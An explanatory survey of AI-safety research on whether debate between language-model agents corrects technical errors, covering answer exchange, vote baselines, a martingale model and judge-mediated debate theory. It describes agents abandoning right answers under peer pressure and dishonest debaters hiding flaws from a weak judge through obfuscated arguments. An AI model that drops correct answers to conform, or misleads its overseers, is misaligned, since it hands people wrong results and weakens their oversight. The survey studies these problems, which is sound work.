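# Whether debate between AI agents reliably corrects errors in technical reasoning

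## How debates between AI agents work and how error correction is measured

In a debate between AI agents, several language models argue about a question to check and improve the answer. A language model is a system that produces text in response to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. Models make mistakes in technical work that look much like good work. For example, a proof may skip a case, a program may fail on an empty list, or a security report may describe a flaw that no attacker could reach. Debate is meant to catch such mistakes by having another agent read the same work and point them out.

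Debate between AI agents can mean either of two procedures. In answer-exchange debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, and a vote or consensus rule determines the final answer. In judge-mediated debate, models argue before a human or AI judge, who decides which answer or claim is correct. The two need different measurements because answer exchange can change the answer itself, while a judge only changes whether anyone accepts it.

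Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judge-mediated debate in *AI safety via debate* as a game for training AI systems, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) later introduced answer exchange in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Their method involved no training and no judge. They showed copies of ChatGPT each other's solutions, asked for an updated answer, and reported higher accuracy.

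### One arithmetic problem, argued both ways

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

Two agents first answer alone. Agent 1 sets up the wrong equation, subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, tries a few values and settles on 225. Agent 2 gets 595. Each agent then receives both solutions and a request for an updated answer. Agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but still subtracts 35 from the emeralds, getting 245 emeralds and a total of 560. Agent 2 keeps 595. After one more exchange, Agent 1 writes that it agrees with the other agent, and both answer 595.

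The debate corrected Agent 1's error, but it took two exchanges. It is hard to tell from the last message whether Agent 1 saw its mistake or gave in. If Agent 2 had been the one confused and just as persistent, the same deference would have led both agents to agree on a wrong answer.

Now suppose the problem goes before a judge. A proposer, the model that offers a solution, answers 560 and shows its working. A critic, the model that assesses or attacks the solution, tells the judge that the figure of 245 emeralds is wrong, because the question doubles the number of rubies and subtracts nothing afterwards. The proposer replies that "35 fewer" applies to the emeralds too. The judge can settle this by rereading one sentence to see what the 35 applies to, without solving the whole problem. If it reads the sentence correctly, it rejects 560, and the protocol has caught an error without necessarily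 producing the right answer. If the proposer had answered 595 and the critic had raised a false objection about the 35, the same check would have led the judge to keep the correct answer.

Irving and colleagues described debate as a symmetrical, zero-sum game. Both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

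Their example of why it might hold is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a little addition and check whether that number is prime. The same idea underlies their theorem about what such a judge could decide in principle. Errors in real proofs and programs can't always be narrowed down to one line like this, and much of the later disagreement about debate is over how often they can.

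### Choices in the design

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a compact definition of answer exchange that shows most of the design choices. Let x be the question and R the set of previous-round answers that agent i may see. One round of debate is a function D that produces the agent's new answer, y = D(x; R). After T rounds, a voting function V turns the N final answers into one. When T = 0, the agents see none of each other's answers, and the result is a majority vote, which picks the most common answer among independent attempts.

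The number of agents N and the number of rounds T depend partly on cost. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds because more was expensive, while Choi and colleagues ran five agents for up to five rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied each number from one to ten on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds. Both trends were small and came from one task, so they are only weak evidence against the assumption that longer discussion improves accuracy.

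The agents may be copies of one model or different models. Copies are convenient but tend to make the same mistakes, called correlated errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Three agents that all misread "35 fewer" in the same way will agree by the end of the first round. Designers try to add variety by mixing models, making each agent's word choice more random, or giving agents personas such as "mathematician" and "programmer".

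Debates before a judge differ in how the agents get their positions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters with assigned sides, who had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. The debater instructions in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also assign each debater an answer to defend, but tell it to adopt the opponent's valid points, and these two instructions can conflict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the agents choose. The proposer defends its own answer, and the critic reads that answer and decides whether to agree. This seems better suited to reviewing code or proofs, since a critic that must always object will also object to correct work.

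Agents in a debate can speak simultaneously or in sequence. Choi and colleagues had all agents update in parallel from the previous round's answers. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer and critic speak at the same time in each round, without seeing each other's current speech. Irving and colleagues had debaters alternate, which allows direct replies but also lets the last speaker make a claim that nobody can answer.

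What each agent sees can affect how well debate works. In answer exchange, agents may read every other agent's answer or only those of a few neighbours, or a central agent may merge the answers into one. Kaesberg and colleagues also tried a version in which agents share their reasoning but withhold their final answers, to weaken the tendency to agree. Sometimes agents see less than the experimenters realise. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that long debate transcripts had exceeded their models' text limit without triggering a warning. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind simple voting to level with it.

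Researchers also choose how much the judge can see. In the self-play training experiment, only the debaters could read the story, so a debater could help the judge just by quoting from it. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, as is usual in code review. This is a harder test of whether argument helps, because the critic has no text to reveal that the judge hasn't seen.

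Finally, a debate needs a way to choose an answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four kinds of vote with three consensus rules. In the votes, agents could choose one solution each, rank the solutions, approve as many as they liked, or divide 25 points among them. The consensus rules required agreement from more than half the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them. Approval voting failed to reach a decision 59% of the time, because the agents were so agreeable that they often approved every solution. The unanimity rule gives each agent a veto. Systems that screen proofs or bug reports sometimes give a critic the same power, and then one mistaken objection is enough to reject a correct result.

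### What a debate has to beat

Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers. If the result is better than one agent's single answer, it could be because the agents corrected each other, or because nine attempts are better than one. The obvious control is to take nine independent attempts and vote. (When one model makes all the attempts, researchers call this self-consistency.)

Ferreira and colleagues ran this control on 23 small open-weight models. Averaged over four tasks in arithmetic, school mathematics and general knowledge, one agent scored 80.4%, debate scored 84.4%, and the nine-answer vote scored 84.8%. Debate's gain over one agent is therefore weak evidence for debate, because the vote gained slightly more.

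Even this comparison favors debate. The agents wrote about as much text in both conditions, but debaters also had to read each other's messages, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took 1.6 times as long. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) counts reading and writing against a single limit. Suppose each agent has 2,000 tokens, the question takes 100 and each peer's message takes 300. In a group of five, a debating agent reads four messages and has 700 tokens left for thinking, while an agent that only votes has 1,900. Under limits of this kind, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The gap nearly disappeared when the limit was loose, so the result applies mainly to systems where tokens are scarce.

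Answer exchange also needs a control in which agents revise without seeing anyone else's work, because models change many of their answers when asked to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice questions after reflecting alone, and 51% after reading its peers' full reasoning. Attributing all of the 51% to debate would therefore greatly overstate its effect. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses solitary revision as its main comparison. For one small model, Ministral, revision alone solved a third of all the mathematics problems where debate got the answer wrong or lost it, while the reverse happened on 6%.

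The usual baseline for judge-mediated debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Comparing the two separates the effect of opposition from the effect of the judge hearing more argument. A consultant told to defend an answer it would not have given makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, so Elasky and colleagues let theirs defend its own solution.

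A judge working alone requires even less computation. It can grade the proposed answer without reading any speeches, or try to solve the problem itself. Researchers are mostly interested in weak judges, which are less capable at the task than the models they judge, because a strong judge could often do without the debaters. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested on abstract grid puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% of the problems by itself and the judge solved 12.5%. Much technical work can instead be checked empirically, such as by running the code or compiling a formal proof.

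### Counting repairs and losses

Comparing accuracy before and after a debate hides most of what happened. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, sort every question into one of four cells, according to whether the group's majority was right at the start and whether it was right at the end. These are their counts for three copies of the model GLM-4.6 on 200 multiple-choice questions:

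| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 | 48 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, a difference of one question, which is no evidence of harm. But eleven group answers changed, five from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, and the accuracy figures show only the net change.

Two rates describe these movements. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong answers that become right during debate, here 5 of 48, or 10.4%. The subversion rate s is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, here 6 of 152, or 3.9%. Other authors call subversion "collapse" or "corruption". Debate caused a net loss of one right answer even though c was higher than s, because about three times as many answers started out right as wrong.

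The break-even rule makes this exact. Let p be the initial accuracy. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, and debate repairs a fraction c of them, which adds (1 − p)c to accuracy. Right answers make up a share p, and debate spoils a fraction s of them, which removes ps. So

new accuracy = p + (1 − p)c − ps,

and debate gains only if (1 − p)c > ps. Dividing through, c must be more than p/(1 − p) times s. There is no theory of how models behave in this; it is bookkeeping, and it holds for any set of questions on which somebody has recorded the answers before and after.

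If initial accuracy is p = 0.7, the correction rate is c = 0.4 and the subversion rate is s = 0.1, then for every 100 questions debate corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 7 right answers wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If the same debaters, with the same two rates, get easier questions and start at p = 0.9, debate corrects 4 answers and makes 9 wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. At that starting point, debate improves accuracy only if the correction rate is more than nine times the subversion rate.

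In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same rule and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) reached it independently. Reitich gives the multiplier as 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a debate that spoils more than one in 19 right answers can't break even, even if it corrects every wrong one. This makes it hard for debate to help strong models on work they already mostly get right.

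The rates at which a model corrects its wrong answers and abandons its right ones also depend on whose solutions it reads. Reitich gave the model Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In each test only one model read the other's work, so this was not a full debate, but whether a debate helps also depends a great deal on which models are paired.

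A debate that passes the break-even point can still waste computing power, because the break-even rule compares it only with the agents' initial answers. Suppose a debate raises accuracy from 70% to 75% by correcting more answers than it makes wrong. If a vote using the same computing power would have reached 76%, the vote would have been the better choice.

A judge's verdict doesn't change the answer, so it needs other measures. These are the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) and the false rejection rate (the share of right answers it rejects). Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right, it accepts 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which makes it a useful filter, but it also rejects 31, 7 of which are right. If 90 of 100 are right, the same judge rejects 17, 9 of which are right, so most of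 its rejections are mistakes.

Whether false acceptance or false rejection is worse depends on the use. Elasky and colleagues worry more about false acceptance because, in training, it rewards a model for flawed reasoning, while false rejection only withholds a reward. They score judges with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. They avoid plain accuracy because a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are right, even though it catches no errors.

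Showing that debate "reliably" corrects errors takes more than a good average in one experiment. Debate should beat the simpler alternative, whether that is a vote, a single critique, a judge alone or a test run. The gain should recur with other models and on other tasks. Debate should also turn few correct answers into wrong ones, because the person who receives a wrong answer cannot tell that the agents originally had the right one.

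## A probability model of agents that exchange answers

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why simple voting is so hard to beat. In their model, each debating agent tallies the answers it receives and shifts its belief to match. Under certain conditions, such agents are no more likely to be right after a debate than before it. How far this applies to real language models depends on how closely they update their beliefs in this way.

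### How the agents form and change beliefs

Suppose a question has K possible answers. Each agent gives every answer a positive weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. For example, if an agent gives two possible answers the weights (6, 4), with the right answer first, its belief in the right answer is 0.6. Weights of (60, 40) give the same belief, but new evidence changes it much less.

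To answer the question, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then picks an answer using those probabilities. The Dirichlet is a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that must add up to 1. The first step represents the agent's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness in how language models choose words. Averaged over both steps, the probability that the agent gives an answer equals its belief in that answer, so an agent with weights (6, 4) is right 60% of the time.

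In each round, the agent counts the answers its neighbours gave in the previous round and adds the counts to its weights. Its neighbours are the agents whose answers it can see, including itself. If an agent with weights (6, 4) counts two right answers and one wrong one, its weights become (8, 5) and its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.615. The agents never examine an argument, so each answer adds 1 whether it came from a careful proof or a lucky guess.

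### Why the expected belief stays the same

A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, because the expected profit on each bet is zero. The theorem is that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if, before each round, that belief equals the average belief of the agent and its neighbours.

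The proof is short. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, S its total weight and n the number of answers it counts. Its weight on the right answer is then pS. Each neighbour is right with a probability equal to its own belief, and those beliefs average p, so the expected number of right answers is np. Therefore

expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

For example, suppose an agent with weights (6, 4) hears three peers who are each right with probability 0.6. It expects to hear 1.8 right answers, so its expected new belief is 7.8/13 = 0.6. (Counting its own answer as well gives 8.4/14, which is also 0.6.) If the peers answer independently, there are four possible outcomes:

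| Right answers heard | Probability | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.692 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.615 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.538 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.462 |

The belief rises more often than it falls, but the falls are larger on average, and the average change is zero. Debate among counters therefore corrects wrong answers exactly as often, on average, as it spoils right ones: (1 − p)c = ps.

The theorem's condition holds when identical agents all see each other's answers, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. It also holds when each agent sees only its own answers, or when identical agents form separate groups and each agent sees everyone in its own group. It can fail when agents see only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the two at the ends see only the middle one. After one round their beliefs could be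 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, which average 0.383, so the middle agent's belief of 0.4 would tend to fall.

The condition also fails when agents differ in ability, but the group may still gain nothing. Suppose one agent has weights (9, 1), another has (6, 4), and each counts both answers. The expected number of right answers is 1.5, so the stronger agent's expected belief falls from 0.9 to 0.875 and the weaker agent's rises from 0.6 to 0.625. The average stays at 0.75. It also stays unchanged in any fully connected group whose agents have equal total weights.

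### What voting adds

If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, at least three of them are right 68.3% of the time. With 101 agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Voting improves accuracy here without any agent changing its answer, because the most likely answer is more likely to win the vote than to be given by any single agent. For the same reason, voting reduces accuracy when each agent is usually wrong. If each of the five is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

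Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if it leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. If five agents with weights (6, 4) exchange answers once and then vote, the majority is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% without the exchange. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), which a few answers can easily swing, the figure drops to 64.6%. This happens because all five agents have heard the same answers, so unusually many wrong answers in the first round make all of them more likely to be wrong. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with an effective group size, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. At ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

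*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the theorem assumes independent errors, but the proof doesn't use independence; only the benefit of voting depends on it. The paper's experiment is a more serious challenge. Debate scored 22.1% and voting 14.0% on questions chosen because a single agent consistently failed them.

But counters would also show some gain on such questions. When most agents are wrong, voting is less accurate than a single agent, and debate recovers part of that loss by occasionally leading every agent to the right answer. With weights of (0.4, 0.6), a vote is right 31.7% of the time before an exchange and 35.4% after it. Beating a single agent would be better evidence that debate itself helps. Accuracy in these debates did rise as the group grew from one agent to five, but choosing questions that a single agent fails also lowers the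 single agent's score.

### Varied answers and informative confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, start from the same counting model and propose two ways to improve on it. The first is to vary the starting answers by drawing ten candidates and starting the debate with five that include as many different answers as possible. They prove that this raises the chance of success, assuming that the selection produces more distinct answers and that debates that start with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed.

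The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which can be false for agents that only count answers. Suppose seven of the ten candidates are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Five random candidates would include 3.5 right answers on average, but the most varied five would include at most two. These agents would then move towards the wrong answers. Variety helps if agents can recognise a right answer that few of them gave.

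It does give them more chances to do so, raising the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small open-weight models. But in ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, which only weakly supports the assumption.

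The second proposal is for each agent to state its confidence, so that others can give more weight to confident answers. If confidence tracks correctness, the expected belief in the right answer should rise. Suppose an agent with weights (6, 4) hears one peer who is right with probability 0.6, and that right answers have weight 2 and wrong ones weight 1. The new belief is 8/12 if the peer is right and 6/11 if it is wrong, so the expected belief is

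0.6 × 8/12 + 0.4 × 6/11 ≈ 0.618.

When correct answers have double weight, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.62, so the belief is no longer a martingale. If wrong answers have the double weight instead, the expected belief falls to 0.58. If both have weight 2, it stays at 0.60.

Zhu and colleagues state this result too broadly. They assume only that right answers receive more than their share of the confidence on average, and one step of their proof treats the average of a ratio as if it were the ratio of two averages. Suppose an agent has weights (0.6, 0.4), and its one peer is right with probability 0.6. The peer's wrong answers always have confidence 0.5, while its right answers have confidence 1 or 0.02 with equal probability, which averages 0.51. This meets the assumption, but the expected belief falls from 0.60 to 0.58. The upward drift is guaranteed if right answers always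 have more confidence than wrong ones, but language models often sound sure when they are wrong, and Zhu and colleagues had to train theirs to give more accurate confidence scores.

### Agents that check the argument

In one of Zhu and colleagues' transcripts, an agent seems to weigh the reasoning behind the answers rather than just count them. The agents were asked which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two said waning crescent, two said full, and one gave the right answer, third quarter. The right answer had the least support and the lowest total confidence, but one of the agents that had said "full" switched to it, explaining that the reasoning for it was stronger. People who set agents to debate a proof hope they will switch for this reason. However, an agent that only counted answers could also pick an unpopular one by chance, so one transcript doesn't refute the model.

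Liu, Chen and colleagues extend the model to include it. In each round, an agent also adds m units of weight based on its own reading of the arguments. If it puts an average share r of them on the right answer, its expected belief changes by

m(r − p) / (new total weight).

For the agent with weights (6, 4), three peers and m = 2, expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.627 if r is 0.8 and falls to 0.587 if r is 0.5. The original theorem's result is the case where r = p, so the agent judges arguments no better than it answers questions. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether debate helps agents that check proof steps, because that depends on whether they are better at checking than at solving. They may not be, since *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) describes mathematics debates in which agents moved towards a wrong answer even though a peer's solution contained useful information.

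Even good checking has diminishing returns in this model, because the agent's total weight grows with every answer it receives. If the advantage in the example stayed constant, the first three rounds would add 2.7, 2.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result with a different model, which Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. In this model, agents judge how well the content of each response fits different possible understandings of the problem. If at least one initial response fits the correct understanding best, debate raises expected accuracy, and under further conditions it beats voting. Yoa and colleagues reconcile the two theories by arguing that debate neither helps nor hurts among symmetric agents, but helps when one response is more informative than the rest. Their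 argument is consistent, but it assumes that agents will respond to the better solution, which is much of what debate's supporters need to show.

The counting theorem also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) makes this point about creative writing, and it also applies to proofs and programs. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and counting the groups. That would work badly for proofs, since two nearly identical proofs can differ in a step that decides whether the proof is correct.

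Running code or compiling a formal proof checks an answer without relying on the agents' judgement. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect check of this kind by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate.

### How well real debates fit

Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds of debate. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of seven tests, which covered medicine, common sense and judgements of helpfulness. The three most technical tests fit the theorem worst. Accuracy fell by four to five points on arithmetic and school mathematics, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, where it dropped in every round. Chance could produce such a decline, but it seems more likely that the agents tended to abandon right answers.

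The published figures also appear to begin after the agents have read each other's answers once. A single Qwen agent scored 81% on arithmetic and 87% on school mathematics, while the debaters averaged 54% and 77% in the first round shown. If the single-agent scores are a fair starting point, the largest losses came before the first published figures. Some of the drop could be due to formatting, because the scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't parse it.

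The results of a more direct test by Choi and colleagues fit the theorem better. They repeated the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy after the round with the accuracy before it. In six comparisons, three with Qwen and three with Llama, the two never differed by more than 2.4 points.

Liu, Chen and colleagues counted the answers that changed after one round of debate between copies of a Qwen3 4B model. Corrections exceeded losses by 5.0, 3.3 and 1.3 points on three sets of competition problems. On MATH500, a broader set on which the model was already more accurate, losses exceeded corrections by 1.6 points. These opposing drifts could cancel out in an average over many tasks.

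*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change, which it shouldn't in a martingale. The experiments included models debating copies of themselves, and models commonly moved further in the direction they already leaned. The tasks were forecasting, contested opinions and academic peer review, so this is only indirect evidence about mathematics, but it suggests that real agents can become more entrenched where counters would not.

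## What has been proved about debate before a judge

The theory of debate before a judge assumes that the debaters argue perfectly, and its theorems concern how much a limited judge can learn by watching them. In principle, the judge can learn a great deal. But the results depend on conditions that real debaters and judges may not meet, and most of the later work tries to weaken those conditions.

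### What a perfect debate could settle

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that size, such as n³ for a question n symbols long. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes impractical. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H and worked out what it could decide with different kinds of help.

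The judge alone can solve the problems in a class called P. If one model shows it a solution x, it can also solve the problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If an opponent then replies with y, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts for every y?" Alice picks x, Bob looks for a y that makes H reject, and Alice is right if no such y exists.

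Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of moves, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps.

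The proof is short, because a textbook result already turns any PSPACE problem into a chain of this kind. The side that is right then always has a winning reply, so perfect play gives the right answer. However, the theorem shows only that each problem has some suitable judge, so a particular engineer or language model may not be suitable. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

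### Narrowing a dispute to one line

The debaters can narrow a dispute by repeatedly halving it, as in the prime-counting example, which leaves the judge little to check. Suppose a calculation starts with 1, and each line is found by doubling the previous number, adding 1 and keeping the last two digits. The eight correct lines are 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 27, 55 and 11. Alice makes a mistake on line 6, writing 37 instead of 27, so she ends with 51 instead of 11.

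Bob disputes the 51, and Alice has to state the halfway value. She says line 4 is 31. Bob agrees, so the error must be in lines 5 to 8. Alice says line 6 is 37, and Bob disagrees, which leaves lines 5 and 6. She says line 5 is 63, and Bob agrees. The judge doubles 63, adds 1, gets 127 and keeps 27, not 37, so Alice loses. The judge has checked only one of the eight lines.

Alice can't avoid being caught by lying about a halfway value, because one of the two halves would still contain an error. If her answer had been right, she could have given the true value every time, and any line Bob chose would have passed. Each exchange halves the number of lines in dispute, so a thousand lines take ten exchanges and a million take twenty.

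When a debate is about a written proof, the critic can take a shortcut by naming the faulty step directly. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice claiming that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the first, she accepts everything before it, so she can't object to an earlier lemma once Bob has defended this one. The judge eventually has to check a single inference, perhaps one full of unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy and left open whether people can check such inferences reliably.

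### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by counting the bits it must read, which they call debate query complexity. They represent a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's name, claimed output and two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

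The main theorem of "Debate is efficient with your time" is that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. If every bit of the question matters, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, because a judge that reads k bits has at most 2ᵏ places it could look, and these must include every bit of the question.

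Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is slightly too low, since 20 is the minimum. Their formula gives 43 if the circuit needed to check the debate has n² gates, where n is the length of the question in bits. Both numbers are tiny, but each query reads a single bit, and most of the bits only tell the judge where to look. A reviewer who has to understand a function or a lemma does far more work per query. The theorem also saves only the judge's time, because one debater still has to write out every gate. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it leaves open what happens when their computing power is limited or when they can't inspect how the judge works, as with a language model.

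### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could win the argument about the eight-line calculation because he could work out the right values himself. In a long or difficult argument, he may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains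 a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten again, so the chance that his chosen range still contains a factor falls roughly tenfold each round.

The judge can't solve this by accepting the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say that about any long argument, including a correct one. In this example, Bob could win by showing the judge the fast test, if the rules let him make his own case. Similarly, a failing test can show that a program is wrong, and a counterexample can show that a claimed theorem is false, without locating the bad line. The problem is most serious when the critic has no such evidence, or when the rules force it to attack a step of the proposer's argument.

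### Writing the argument out in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid hidden flaws by making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater does work proportional to about T log T, and the judge consults a human a fixed number of times, however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the critic has time to read every line and no line is too hard to check.

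The same result holds when the proposer has to find the solution as well as justify it, which is closer to how a model would produce a new proof. Both cases require a complete argument of manageable length that a person could in principle verify from start to finish. This is demanding for software because, as the later prover-estimator paper points out, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how a person would judge any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues wonder whether this assumes too much ability on the debaters' part.

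People also disagree about individual steps, so the proposer can state the probability that a person would answer yes. In an example about reviewing studies of caffeine, the proposer might say that three quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in one study. If the critic objects, the judge asks some raters and compares their answers with the stated probability. The two debaters generate the random choices in the calculation together, so that neither can pick outcomes that favor its side. Irving and colleagues raised that problem in 2018 but did not solve it.

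This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. If changing the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most Kδ, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K². When all T steps of an argument must hold, K can be as large as T, and debate then doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed.

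Even when K is small, a constant number of human judgements may still be large. With K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers on the disputed step under the figures in the published protocol. A more careful analysis would reduce this number, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants when they checked the theorem by computer. But the theorem describes how the work grows with the length of the argument, not how much work a review would take.

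The judge may not need two debaters. For calculations with exact mathematical definitions, cryptographers have long known how one untrusted prover can convince a much weaker checker. Their general methods don't work when some steps depend on human judgement, which has no known formula. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give a single-prover method for calculations whose result still holds when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If the result tolerates errors in a fraction ε of the judgements, their most efficient method needs on the order of 1/ε spot checks. They prefer this to debate because debate relies on the assumption that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

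Spot checks suit a survey of evidence much better than an informal proof. A few misread studies rarely change a survey's conclusion, but one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof, and a random sample will probably miss that step.

### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate still narrows to one part of an argument, but the critic no longer has to say where the mistake is. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate. If Alice has named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she earns a reward proportional to its size.

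Suppose that one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't benefit from the flaw because she can't find it either. If she picks a claim at random, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

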